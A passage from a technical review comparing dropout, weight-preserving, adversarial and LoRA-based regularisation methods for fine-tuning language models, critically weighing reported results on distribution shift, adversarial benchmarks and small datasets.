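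Combining the same results in other ways can change whether word dropout scores better than plain fine-tuning. On SST-2, word dropout has a composite of −1.1 per cent, but the simple average of its five scores, with ECE subtracted from 100, is 87.2, against 86.8 for plain fine-tuning. On MNLI, the simple averages are nearly equal, at 76.4 and 76.5. Kim and colleagues also rank all 14 methods on each measure, and word dropout has a better average rank than plain fine-tuning on both tasks.

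A composite is a poor basis for choosing a method because the sign can depend on the formula. It is safer to pick the one or two measures that matter for the intended use, limit acceptable losses in the others, and look at the individual datasets. A team that needs shift accuracy on reviews would then find no reason here to prefer any of the three methods to plain fine-tuning.

### Why HiddenCut's earlier gains shrank

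In the tests by Kim and colleagues, HiddenCut lost 0.4 points on edited film reviews, but Chen and colleagues had found a gain of 2.0 on reviews from the same collection. Its gains were also smaller on HANS (1.1 points against 3.4) and on Adversarial NLI (0.4 against 1.6). The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they used different test sets. Kim and colleagues left out PAWS-QQP and the contrast set, and added poetry and several inference sets. That difference doesn't explain the smaller gains on the tests that the papers share.

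Model size is a likely reason. Chen and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, which left more room for improvement. Across the two papers, plain RoBERTa-large scored 3.4 points higher than plain RoBERTa-base on the edited reviews and 7.9 points higher on HANS. Both differences are larger than HiddenCut's gains on RoBERTa-base. A larger pretrained model may already have learned much of what a smaller one learns from HiddenCut. The differences also suggest that someone who has the resources to use the larger model should try it before HiddenCut.

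Luck is another possible explanation, since the earlier gains are based on one score per test, while Kim and colleagues average three seeds. Results in a paper that introduces a method are also more likely to be lucky, because the method would probably have gone unpublished if it had done badly.

The two versions of HiddenCut also differ in training. Kim and colleagues replaced the original consistency loss with the two-way KL penalty and selected settings on in-distribution data, so HiddenCut might have done better with the original loss and more suitable settings. Running both versions on RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large with the same seeds would separate these explanations. Until then, the three-seed results are the better evidence for RoBERTa-large, and the gains on RoBERTa-base remain plausible but unconfirmed.

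### R-Drop on AdvGLUE

In a second comparison, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (*ROSE*, 2022) tested R-Drop on more tasks and two model sizes. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large on four GLUE tasks and tested them on the matching AdvGLUE development sets, with five seeds per method. They avoided automatic attacks because these can produce invalid or ambiguous examples. The table also includes FreeLB, the adversarial training method.

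| Model and method | SST-2 | RTE | QNLI | QQP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain | 24.05 | 28.15 | 27.43 | 19.49 | 24.8 |
| Base, R-Drop | 27.84 | 31.36 | 28.92 | 37.44 | 31.4 |
| Base, FreeLB | 35.81 | 32.10 | 36.22 | 44.10 | 37.1 |
| Large, plain | 56.08 | 61.73 | 63.38 | 40.60 | 55.4 |
| Large, R-Drop | 53.38 | 66.67 | 55.95 | 44.80 | 55.2 |
| Large, FreeLB | 59.32 | 66.91 | 62.30 | 48.21 | 59.2 |

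With the base model, R-Drop raised all four scores on the adversarial examples compared with plain fine-tuning, by an average of 6.6 points. About two thirds of the total gain came from QQP, where accuracy nearly doubled. Every base-model score in the table is below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, since each task has two labels.

With the large model, R-Drop gained four to five points on RTE and QQP but lost 2.7 on SST-2 and 7.4 on QNLI, so its average barely changed. Jiang and colleagues don't report spreads, and the AdvGLUE sets are small. The SST-2 set has 148 sentences, so the loss there is about four sentences. Kim and colleagues tested R-Drop on the same set with the same pretrained model, and it scored 0.7 points below plain fine-tuning. R-Drop's apparent resistance to attack on SST-2 therefore seems to depend heavily on the TextFooler sets.

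FreeLB beat R-Drop's average by 5.7 points with the base model and 4.0 with the large one. This agrees with a general judgement in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) that regularisation usually takes less compute than adversarial training but can give weaker protection against targeted attacks. In the RoAST comparison, however, FreeLB scored only 1.1 points higher than R-Drop on the adversarial sentiment sets and 1.8 points lower on the adversarial inference sets.

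Jiang and colleagues also tested their own method, ROSE. Its first-order version makes two dropout passes, as R-Drop does, and measures how strongly each weight affects the disagreement between them. It then updates only the less sensitive weights in that step, for example the least sensitive 60 per cent. It uses the disagreement only to choose these weights, not as a penalty in the training loss.

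First-order ROSE averaged 40.4 on AdvGLUE with the base model and 63.2 with the large one, well above R-Drop. Adding R-Drop's penalty to first-order ROSE lowered these averages to 37.7 and 58.6. Two dropout passes may be more useful for deciding which weights to train than for forcing predictions to agree. But the combined version mostly reused settings from the separate experiments, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

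ROSE's robustness came with some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. With the base model, its first-order version scored 89.6 per cent on ordinary QQP questions, compared with 91.6 for plain fine-tuning and 91.9 for R-Drop. A user who rarely faces attacks might reasonably prefer R-Drop.

### Higher dropout rates with little data

A simpler alternative is to raise BERT's existing dropout rate. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Towards Robust Low-Resource Fine-Tuning with Multi-View Compressed Representations* with 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 training examples. They raised the rate in all layers to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 and kept the best result. They use "robust" to mean resistant to overfitting on small datasets, so their tests include no attacks or challenge sets.

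They fine-tuned BERT-base on two inference tasks and two review tasks, and the multilingual XLM-R-base on finding names and labelling parts of speech. They trained the multilingual models only on English and tested them in other languages, so those results measure transfer to unfamiliar data. The table gives averages over the four training-set sizes, with three runs at each size. The last column gives results for their own method, which compresses and reconstructs the hidden states after an early layer during training.

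| Task | Plain | Higher dropout | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | 61.61 | 61.96 | 63.73 |
| MNLI (inference) | 48.67 | 48.28 | 50.79 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 79.11 | 80.42 | 81.41 |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 45.33 | 45.20 | 46.92 |
| Names, other languages | 51.45 | 51.42 | 52.11 |
| Parts of speech, other languages | 71.50 | 71.54 | 72.09 |

Higher dropout helped noticeably only on IMDB, and mostly with very little data. With 100 reviews, accuracy rose from 72.0 to 75.9 per cent, but the standard deviations were 4.8 points for plain fine-tuning and 2.7 for higher dropout. With 1,000 reviews, accuracy fell by 0.4 points. On MNLI with 200 examples, higher dropout lowered accuracy from 45.6 to 43.3 per cent, a loss larger than the sum of the two methods' standard deviations.

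The lowest dropout rate Liu and colleagues tried was 0.25, compared with BERT's usual 0.1, so a smaller increase might do better. Choosing among rates is also difficult with so little data. They made the development set the same size as the training set, and accuracy near 50 per cent on 100 examples has a standard error of five points, which is larger than almost any effect of dropout in their results.

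Average scores for transfer to other languages stayed within 0.04 points of plain fine-tuning. The compression method gained about 0.6 points on each of these two tasks and between 1.6 and 2.3 on the others. Disturbing hidden states during training can therefore help when data are scarce, but removing more scattered units is apparently not enough. Chen and colleagues' objection that scattered deletions hide too little would explain this, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

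## Methods that keep the model close to its pretrained weights

Word dropout, HiddenCut and R-Drop did not raise average accuracy on shifted data in tests by Kim and colleagues. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning damages general features the model learned in pretraining, and adding noise does little to prevent this. Other methods therefore limit how far fine-tuning moves the weights. In the same tests, two of these methods, weight consolidation and LP-FT, beat plain fine-tuning by 0.7 and 0.9 points on ordinary reviews from new sources. The evidence is weaker for other tasks and other pretrained models, and a method can freeze most of the network and still perform badly.

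### How fine-tuning can distort features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the output layer. Across ten image datasets, fine-tuning averaged 85 per cent accuracy on in-distribution images, against 83 per cent for linear probing, but only 59 per cent on images from a shifted distribution, against 66 per cent.

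Their explanation starts from a linear model that turns an input x into features Bx and then into a prediction vᵀBx. For an example with the correct output y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

2(vᵀBx − y) v xᵀ

Every update to B is built from training inputs, so it changes the features only in directions that the training data cover. Meanwhile, the output layer v adapts to the changed features.

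Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, pretraining has produced the single feature x₁ + x₂, and x₂ is always 0 in the training data. Linear probing learns to multiply the feature by 2, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning from a multiplier of 0 raises both the multiplier and the feature's weight on x₁. With very small steps, the multiplier ends at about 1.25 and the weight at about 1.60. Their product is 2, so the model fits the training data perfectly. But the feature's weight on x₂ is still 1, so the model outputs 1.25x₂ instead of 2x₂. Stopping early wouldn't help, because the multiplier is lower earlier in training.

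LP-FT first trains only the output layer, then fine-tunes the whole network. In this example, the second stage starts with a multiplier of 2 and no error, so the feature never changes. In the image tests, LP-FT beat full fine-tuning by about one point in distribution and ten points on shifted data, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

Dropout on the features doesn't prevent the distortion. A mask changes the size of each update to B, but the update is still built from training inputs, so features in directions those inputs don't cover don't change while the output layer does.

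The theory assumes good pretrained features and a large shift. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained model, or test images very similar to the training images, full fine-tuning could beat linear probing on the new data too. Their tests also don't establish how much distortion matters for text.

### Representation collapse

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020) argues that a language model's representations degrade during fine-tuning and then generalise worse. Its method, R3F, adds a little random noise to the model's input vectors and penalises the resulting change in the prediction. The paper claims better results than adversarial training with less computation.

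*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022), which introduced the REPINA method, defines collapse as a loss of expressive power in the representations, regardless of performance on the pretraining task. For example, fine-tuning might give every complaint nearly the same hidden state, so that a new classifier could no longer tell complaints about food from complaints about service. If fine-tuning only rearranged the hidden states reversibly, the old output layer would fail but the information would still be there, which would be forgetting without collapse.

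Kim and colleagues provide indirect evidence from longer plain fine-tuning, which was already doing harm after 20 epochs. By epoch 100, accuracy under distribution shift had fallen from 91.8 to 87.5 per cent and AUROC from 86.7 to 67.6. They conclude that preserving the pretrained weights is critical, but in-distribution accuracy also fell by three points, so ordinary overfitting may explain much of the damage.

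### Pulling weights back

Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, which takes no account of what a pretrained model has learned. Weight consolidation, which Sanyuan Chen and others introduced in 2020, pulls them towards their pretrained values instead. It adds a penalty proportional to

Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ is a weight's current value and θᵢ⁰ its pretrained value. Doubling a weight's distance from its starting point quadruples its penalty, so the method tolerates many small changes better than a few large ones.

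Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, get a similar pull from random replacement. Where dropout sets units to zero, Mixout returns random weights to their pretrained values for one training step. If Δ is a weight's change since pretraining and p is the probability of returning it, the step uses

θ⁰ + mΔ / (1 − p)

where m is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Take a weight that was 2.0 after pretraining and is now 2.3. With p at 0.5, the step uses either 2.0 or 2.6, which average 2.3. With p at 0.9, it uses 2.0 nine times out of ten and 5.0 the rest of the time.

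The variance of this random value is Δ²p / (1 − p), which grows from zero as the weight moves away from its pretrained value. Wherever the loss curves upwards, variance raises the average loss, so training favours weights near their starting point. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the variance nine times as large. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) likewise describes Mixout as a penalty that grows with p. That analysis assumes a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss near the pretrained weights, which a transformer may not have.

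Lee and colleagues report that Mixout made fine-tuning BERT on GLUE tasks much more stable and raised its average accuracy. The most recent evidence on new domains comes from work on images. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) finds that Mixout helps on new domains only when the probability of swapping a weight back to its pretrained value is very high. In convolutional networks, swapping back whole blocks of weights works better than swapping back scattered ones. The paper also reports that ordinary dropout can disrupt a pretrained model's features. If these results carry over to text, a low swap rate could make training steadier without making the model more robust.

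### Updating part of the network

Child-Tuning (2021) keeps most weights at their pretrained values. The version described in *Bi-Drop* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2023) scores each weight before training by summing its squared gradients over the training examples, then trains only the highest-scoring weights. This selection stays fixed throughout training, even though the gradients are computed while the model's output layer is still untrained.

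Bi-Drop makes a new selection at every step. It runs the same batch through the model several times with different dropout masks and compares the gradients. If a weight θ has gradients g₁ to g_k with an average of μ, its score is

(|μ| / √Σⱼ(gⱼ − μ)²) · (|μ| / |θ|)

The first factor is larger for weights whose gradients agree across masks, and the second is larger for weights whose gradients are large relative to the weight itself. Suppose two weights of equal size have gradients under two masks of 0.5 and 0.3 for the first weight, and 0.9 and −0.1 for the second. Both average 0.4, but the first factor is 2.8 for the first weight and 0.6 for the second, so Bi-Drop ranks the first weight higher. Jiang and colleagues built ROSE on a similar idea.

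Tong and colleagues compared these methods on BERT-large, with ten seeds each. The first column of scores is the average over CoLA, MRPC, RTE and STS-B. For the other two columns, they trained on only 5,000 natural language inference examples and tested on other natural language inference datasets.

| Method | Four small GLUE tasks | Trained on SNLI, tested elsewhere | Trained on MNLI, tested elsewhere |
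|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 78.71 | 61.08 | 67.15 |
| Weight consolidation | 79.28 | – | – |
| Mixout | 79.36 | – | – |
| Child-Tuning | 79.49 | 61.40 | 67.80 |
| R3F | 79.64 | – | – |
| R-Drop | 79.96 | 61.56 | 67.87 |
| Bi-Drop | 80.26 | 63.22 | 68.18 |

R-Drop doesn't restrict the weights, but it beat Mixout, weight consolidation and Child-Tuning on the small GLUE tasks. It also gained 0.5 and 0.7 points on unfamiliar inference data, but lost 1.6 points in tests by Kim and colleagues. They used a stronger model and all 393,000 MNLI examples, so R-Drop may help with such data mainly when training examples are scarce.

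Bi-Drop did best, but it is Tong and colleagues' own method. The last column also includes a second MNLI set, which is similar to the data that a model trained on MNLI has already seen. On SNLI and SICK alone, Bi-Drop's gain over plain fine-tuning is 1.2 points.

They also tested for collapse more directly by fine-tuning a model on one task, freezing it, and training only a new output layer for another task. Models fine-tuned on MRPC and RTE with Bi-Drop scored 3.5 and 3.3 points higher on CoLA, respectively, than those with plain fine-tuning. Bi-Drop evidently preserved more of the information needed for CoLA.

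### Noise chosen to do harm

Adversarial training disturbs the input too, but it calculates the disturbance instead of drawing it at random. If x stands for a text's word vectors and δ for a change of limited size, the method looks for weights θ that achieve

min_θ average of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} Loss(x + δ, y)

The inner step finds the change δ that raises the model's loss most, and the outer step updates the weights to reduce the loss under that change. FreeLB takes several gradient steps to find δ and reuses the gradients from those steps to update the weights. SMART combines adversarial noise with a penalty on predictions that drift from those of a running average of the model's recent weights, which limits abrupt changes to the model.

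Noise chosen to increase the loss has a much larger effect on it than random noise of the same size. A small change δ of length ε to the word vectors alters the loss by about g · δ, where g is the gradient with respect to those vectors. This is ε‖g‖ in the worst direction, but typically about ε‖g‖ / √n in a random direction in n dimensions. The word vectors of a 20-token text in BERT-base contain 15,360 numbers, so the chosen change has about 124 times the effect. Chosen noise also leaves every word in place, unlike random deletion, so the label should still fit.

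*Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) proves that dropout training gives performance guarantees for data produced by multiplying the training data's values by random factors. If the inputs are word counts, multiplication can reduce the count of "horrible" to zero, but it can't add a word that the review doesn't contain, and text from a new domain contains many such words. The paper offers its result as a foundation for understanding dropout in neural networks, so it gives no guarantee for a fine-tuned BERT.

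There is good evidence that adversarial training helps models withstand word swaps. *SemRoDe* (2024) tested news classifiers against TextFooler attacks. Accuracy under attack was 30.4 per cent with plain fine-tuning and 52.8 per cent with FreeLB++, a variant of FreeLB that takes more steps. Accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96.2 to 95.4 per cent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* claims such benefits only for the types of attack used during training, which doesn't cover a change of domain, such as applying a film review classifier to restaurant reviews.

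### How RoAST combines the two ideas

Adversarial training can push a model away from its pretrained state. Kim and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training changed the hidden states more, and they designed RoAST to limit that change.

1. Change the word vectors in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Compute the loss on the original and changed inputs, plus a two-way KL penalty for disagreement between the predictions.
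3. Update only some of the weights, mostly those with large squared gradients in the previous epoch.

The third step ranks all weights by importance on a scale from 0 to 1. A weight with rank s then has the update probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β(s − α)))

With α at 0.9 and β at 10, the most important weight has a 0.88 probability of being updated, a weight at rank 0.9 has a probability of 0.5, and a weight in the middle of the ranking is almost never updated. On average, about 11 per cent of the weights are updated each epoch. The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, so it would favour the least important weights.

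RoAST's control experiments cast doubt on how much the ranking matters. With random rankings, the sentiment models scored 92.25 per cent on shifted data and 72.68 on adversarial data, compared with 92.38 and 72.57 for the full method. The inference results were also close. RoAST's lead over random selection comes mostly from other measures, such as AUROC on the inference task.

### Results on the shared tests

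On the sentiment task, average shift accuracy was 92.15 per cent for weight consolidation and 91.85 for LP-FT, compared with 91.79 for plain fine-tuning. The table gives the change from plain fine-tuning in points and shows a clear pattern that these averages hide.

| Method | Yelp, IMDB and Amazon reviews | Edited film reviews | TextFooler against RoBERTa | DynaSent and AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
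| Weight consolidation | +0.7 | +0.1 | +9.8 | +3.1 |
| LP-FT | +0.9 | −1.8 | +12.0 | +5.2 |
| Child-Tuning | +0.5 | +0.1 | +9.0 | +1.6 |
| RoAST | +0.5 | +0.3 | +15.3 | +4.0 |
| R3F | −0.1 | −0.8 | +13.1 | −0.6 |
| FreeLB | +0.1 | −0.5 | +12.1 | +1.8 |
| SMART | −0.4 | −1.3 | +19.4 | −1.8 |

The four methods that restrict changes to the weights all improved accuracy on ordinary reviews. R3F, FreeLB and SMART barely changed it, and the dropout-style methods lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points. LP-FT cut the error rate on Yelp by nearly a third, from 3.6 to 2.5 per cent. For both LP-FT and weight consolidation, the gains on all three sets are more than three standard errors.

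The same four methods also improved results on DynaSent and AdvGLUE, where the dropout-style methods did not. But none of them helped much on the edited film reviews, and LP-FT did clearly worse there. Keeping general features helps a model handle new vocabulary and style, but it does not train the model to ignore a shortcut that still predicts the labels in the training data.

Kim and colleagues chose the learning rate for LP-FT from three values, one of them a tenth of the usual rate, but give a single learning rate for the general setup. This may have given LP-FT an advantage unrelated to its two stages, since a lower rate also keeps weights close to where they started. Testing plain fine-tuning with the same three rates would show how much the first stage contributes.

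On the inference task, average shift accuracy was 65.04 for weight consolidation and 64.70 for LP-FT, against 64.31 for plain fine-tuning. With three seeds, weight consolidation's gain of 0.73 points is only 1.6 standard errors, and LP-FT's gain is smaller. Neither method improved adversarial accuracy by more than half a point. When Kim and colleagues added adversarial noise to weight consolidation, adversarial accuracy rose from 49.0 to 51.0 per cent and shift accuracy stayed at about 65, so noise and consolidation can work together without RoAST's masks.

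Weight consolidation is also less reliable with other pretrained models. Across six encoders and both tasks, it raised shift accuracy in seven of 12 cases. With GPT2-large, a generative model, it lowered shift accuracy on the sentiment task from 84.3 to 80.7 per cent. The encoder comparison reused the settings found for RoBERTa-large. Kim and colleagues suggest that methods and settings developed for encoders may suit GPT2 badly. The strength of the pull towards the pretrained weights is therefore worth retuning for a different model.

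RoAST also raised accuracy under distribution shift in seven of the 12 encoder cases, but lowered it for GPT2-large. It raised adversarial accuracy in all 13 cases, so the evidence that it defends against adversarial text is stronger than the evidence that it helps with new domains.

Child-Tuning's results on MNLI show that freezing most of the network isn't enough to preserve robustness. Compared with plain fine-tuning, adversarial accuracy fell by 2.1 points to 46.5 per cent and AUROC by 5.5 points to 86.6, while shift accuracy hardly changed, at 64.1. Child-Tuning had the worst average rank of the 14 methods. Its AUROC had a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so one bad run may account for much of that loss. But Child-Tuning updates the weights with the largest gradients, and changing a few influential weights can still alter the features a great deal.

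### Very large dropout

Zhang and Bottou (2024), in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, give an example in which noise helps. They fine-tuned pretrained image models with a dropout rate of about 90 per cent, applied only to the vector that feeds the output layer. Each of their four datasets has four parts, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained on three parts of each dataset, tested on the fourth and chose settings by in-distribution accuracy.

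| Dropout rate | 0% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the unseen part | 72.0 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 73.5 |

These results are for ResNet50, a convolutional network. The alternatives averaged either the weights or the predictions of several saved versions of a model, and the best of them reached 72.9. With a large vision transformer, the 90 per cent rate raised average accuracy from 70.5 to 71.4.

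Their explanation is based on redundant features. Training normally keeps a feature only if it reduces the error beyond what the other features already achieve. If one feature already predicts the label, the model tends not to use a second that carries the same information, even though the second may be the one that still predicts the label in a new domain. At a dropout rate of 90 per cent, a model that relies on one feature loses it in nine passes out of ten. If the model relies on 20 redundant features instead, at least one remains in 88 per cent of passes.

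They argue that this works because fine-tuning mostly reuses features that pretraining produced. When they trained from scratch, the best dropout rate was close to zero. With a less thoroughly pretrained ResNet50, the 90 per cent rate improved the result by only 0.6 points, to 70.6, which was below plain fine-tuning of the better pretrained network (72.0). Very large dropout therefore depends on good pretrained features as much as LP-FT does. LP-FT protects those features, while very large dropout makes the output layer use more of them, so the two approaches conflict less than they seem to.

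Zhang and Bottou tested only images. The closest results on text come from Liu and colleagues, who found little benefit from raising BERT's dropout rate to as much as 75 per cent. But they raised it in every layer, which disturbs the features. A fair test on text would leave the inner layers at 10 per cent and apply the 90 per cent rate only to the classifier's input vector. In BERT-base, this would keep about 77 of the vector's 768 numbers on each pass.

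As with word dropout, the benefit may not extend to challenge sets. Zhang and Bottou explain the method in terms of features that are missing from new data, but a challenge set still contains the misleading feature.

### Surviving a later round of fine-tuning

The recent paper *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* tests whether generative models keep a skill when someone else fine-tunes them again. Models with 135 million and 1 billion weights go through general pretraining, then training on a target skill, then fine-tuning on something unrelated. In one experiment, the target was text about music and the later material was about chemistry.

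Mixing some of the music data into pretraining barely changed the model's loss on music straight after the second stage, but models with more early exposure had forgotten less after the chemistry stage. Dropout during the second stage also improved the balance between keeping the old skill and learning the new one, as did replay, which mixes in earlier data.

These results are about retention, measured by loss on held-out text, rather than accuracy on shifted or adversarial text. They also apply to the developer who trains the model before release. Someone who fine-tunes a public model can't change how it acquired its features, but the results are a reason to use dropout if another round of fine-tuning will follow.

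## Fine-tuning generative models with adapters

People usually fine-tune a large generative model by freezing its pretrained weights and training a small set of new ones, called an adapter. The most popular kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Adapters still overfit small datasets, and in those cases dropout can raise accuracy on ordinary test data by about a percentage point. It makes little difference when training lasts only two or three passes over the data. There is little evidence on whether dropout helps with unfamiliar subjects, but it is slightly more encouraging than the evidence for encoders.

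Generative models can also fail in more ways than classifiers. Besides shifted data and attacks, Kumar and Mishra list answers that change when a prompt is reworded, and manipulation that gets the model to produce harmful content.

### How LoRA works

LoRA adds a correction to selected weight matrices. If W is a frozen matrix and x is the vector that enters it, the layer computes

h = Wx + (c / r) · BAx

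The matrix A compresses x to r numbers, and B expands them into a correction the size of the layer's output. The rank r is usually small, and c is a scaling constant that most papers call alpha. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. After training, the user can add the scaled product BA to W, so inference is no slower.

A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix W contains 1,048,576 weights, but at rank 8, A and B together contain only 16,384. Wang and colleagues adapted two such matrices in each of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers, which gave them 0.79 million weights to train, or 0.22 per cent of the model.

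The adapter has over 300 weights for each training example in RTE, so it could still overfit despite its small size. As Wang and colleagues raised the rank, scores first improved and then declined.

### Pretraining without dropout

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* tests whether dropout helps when a model sees its training text only once. The researchers pretrained BERT on 10 billion tokens of web text with drop rates of 0 and 0.1. They also pretrained Pythia, a family of generative models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights and drop rates of 0 and 0.3. Another version of Pythia used dropout only for the first 35 per cent of training.

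The models without dropout did best on every measure of ability. They predicted held-out text better, and the Pythia models more often assigned a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. After fine-tuning, the BERT model without dropout was better at answering questions about a passage and marginally more accurate on MNLI. Early dropout was also worse than none. In the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 reduced performance less than 0.3 did, so the results at 0.3 probably overstate the harm from a rate like BERT's usual 0.1. None of these tests used shifted or adversarial text, so they don't show which models are more robust.

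This result may not apply to fine-tuning. In a single pass over the training data, almost every batch is new text, so memorising a passage that won't recur helps the model little. Dropout has little overfitting to prevent, and its noise slows learning. Fine-tuning on RTE repeats the same 2,500 examples several times, and memorising them lowers the training loss without necessarily improving performance on new ones. The same researchers used dropout when they fine-tuned BERT, at a rate of 0.1 for two passes over the question-answering data and 0.15 for three passes over MNLI.

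### Short and long runs

Huang and Balestriero (2024), in *ALLoRA*, argue that LoRA users should also stop using dropout, because fine-tuning runs are short. They tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a small generative model, to identify people's occupations from written descriptions. The table gives its accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Drop rate | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 passes | 77.92 | 77.96 | 77.68 | 77.44 | 77.22 |
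| After 10 passes | 78.00 | 79.95 | 80.50 | 80.77 | 80.65 |
| Best pass | 79.81 | 80.27 | 80.54 | 80.78 | 80.65 |
| Number of the best pass | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

A dropout rate of 0.2 lowered accuracy by half a point after three passes but raised it by 2.8 points after ten. Much of that gain arose because the model without dropout got worse after its sixth pass. If training stops at each model's best pass, the gain shrinks to one point. Early stopping therefore provides about two thirds of the benefit with less training, although the highest accuracy still requires dropout and longer training.

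Their theoretical argument concerns a linear model with a squared-error loss. If k is the probability of keeping each of the r numbers between A and B, then dropout, averaged over all possible masks, adds the penalty

(1/k − 1) · Σⱼ ‖X aⱼ bⱼ‖²

where X holds the training inputs and aⱼbⱼ is the part of the correction that passes through number j. This discourages large corrections. A real run uses only a sample of masks, so the loss it sees differs from this average. Huang and Balestriero prove an upper limit on the expected difference that shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving the limit takes four times as many steps. They conclude that a short run gets the noise without the regularisation.

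That conclusion is too strong. Ordinary training also works from noisy estimates, because each step uses only a small batch. In addition, the formula covers dropping the r numbers, but widely used LoRA code drops entries of x before they reach A.

Their other objection is more specific to LoRA. Because B starts at zero, A receives no gradient until B has grown. The dropout penalty acts on B from the start, which delays B's growth and therefore A's learning. In a small image-classification test, changing the drop rate changed the final size of A by about 30 per cent and that of B by more than 500 per cent.

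These effects hardly matter at a low dropout rate. Huang and Balestriero's method replaces LoRA's scaling constant with a learning rate that falls as the correction grows. They tested it without dropout and with a dropout rate of 0.05. After two passes over the training data, the average difference across 27 comparisons was 0.06 points. After three passes with Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, both versions averaged 81.4 per cent on eight commonsense tasks.

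Common advice also favours low dropout rates. *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025) cites rates suggested by the developers of QLoRA, which saves memory by storing the frozen weights in four bits each. They suggest 0.1 for models with 7 or 13 billion weights and 0.05 for those with 33 or 65 billion. The brainwave study used a rate of 0.5 on a model with only 5.8 million weights, and the gains from dropout typically grew with the adapter's rank. This makes sense if larger adapters overfit more, but results from brain recordings may not apply to text.

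### Dropping rows and columns of the adapter

Lin, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control*, remove random columns of A and random rows of B. Each column of A corresponds to one input entry, and each row of B to one output entry. They leave the r numbers in between alone, because dropping those would lower the adapter's rank. With a drop rate of p, each entry of the product BA becomes zero with probability

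1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

A dropout rate of 0.5 removes 75 per cent of the correction on average. Training averages the loss over several masks. At inference, the method keeps dropout on and averages the predictions from several masks, which requires extra computation.

On DeBERTaV3-base, an encoder, the method raised the GLUE average from 88.50 to 89.54 in tests with five seeds. The largest gain was on RTE, from 85.20 to 88.09, or about eight more sentence pairs classified correctly. With AdaLoRA, which prunes less important parts of the adapter, the average rose only from 89.46 to 89.70. Dropout thus adds little when another method already chooses the adapter's size well.

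Calibration on ordinary test data also improved, with ECE falling from 14.45 to 9.88 on RTE, from 11.00 to 8.56 on MRPC and from 3.61 to 3.07 on SST-2. Averaging several predictions usually lowers confidence, so some of this improvement may come from averaging at inference rather than training with dropout.

Lin and colleagues also report that their method does better with this averaging than with dropout switched off at inference. The formula in their paper doesn't scale up the entries that survive dropout. If their code follows the formula, then with a dropout rate of 0.5, switching dropout off makes the average correction four times as large as in training, which could explain part of the difference.

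Their most relevant test for chatbots used Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They tuned it on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, then measured its general knowledge with MMLU. The untuned model scored 40.79 per cent, ordinary LoRA 40.61 and their method 42.47. The 0.18-point drop with LoRA, which they read as a sign of overfitting, is well within sampling error on about 14,000 questions. The 1.9-point gain from dropout is too large for sampling error alone, and is some evidence that dropout helps a model use its earlier knowledge after instruction tuning. Variation between training runs or the averaging at inference could account for part of the gain.

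### DropKey, DropAttention and HiddenCut with LoRA

Wang and colleagues trained models with LoRA and compared HiddenCut with two methods that act on attention. DropKey hides tokens from attention by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. DropAttention sets attention weights to zero after the softmax and rescales the rest so they sum to one.

DropKey and DropAttention produce the same output for the same mask. If a token's scores for three others are 2, 1 and 0 and either method drops the first, the other two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The methods differ only in how training calculates the gradients. DropAttention treats the number it divides the remaining weights by as a constant, although that number depends on the scores. Here, it calculates the gradient of the second token's weight with respect to that token's score as 0.55, when the true value is 0.20. It also adjusts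 the score of the dropped token, although that score had no influence on the output. These errors are larger when the dropped token has a high score.

The table gives results for RoBERTa-large, with the best dropping pattern for each method. DropKey worked best when it hid a token from every other token in the same head, and HiddenCut worked best when it dropped scattered values.

| Training with LoRA | RTE | MRPC | STS-B | SST-2 | Average |
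|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added dropout | 84.48 | 89.95 | 91.96 | 95.99 | 90.60 |
| DropAttention | 86.28 | 89.95 | 92.21 | 96.10 | 91.14 |
| HiddenCut | 87.00 | 90.69 | 91.94 | 96.10 | 91.43 |
| DropKey | 87.36 | 90.93 | 92.25 | 96.22 | 91.69 |
| HiddenKey | 88.10 | 91.20 | 92.30 | 96.44 | 92.01 |

HiddenKey, introduced in the same study that tested it, combines DropKey, HiddenCut and R-Drop's penalty. Most of the average gain for each method comes from RTE, where DropKey classified just one more sentence pair correctly than HiddenCut. The results support using some form of dropout with LoRA on small datasets, but the differences between methods are too small to show which form is best. Also dropping parts of the input, as Cutoff does, did not improve HiddenKey's results.

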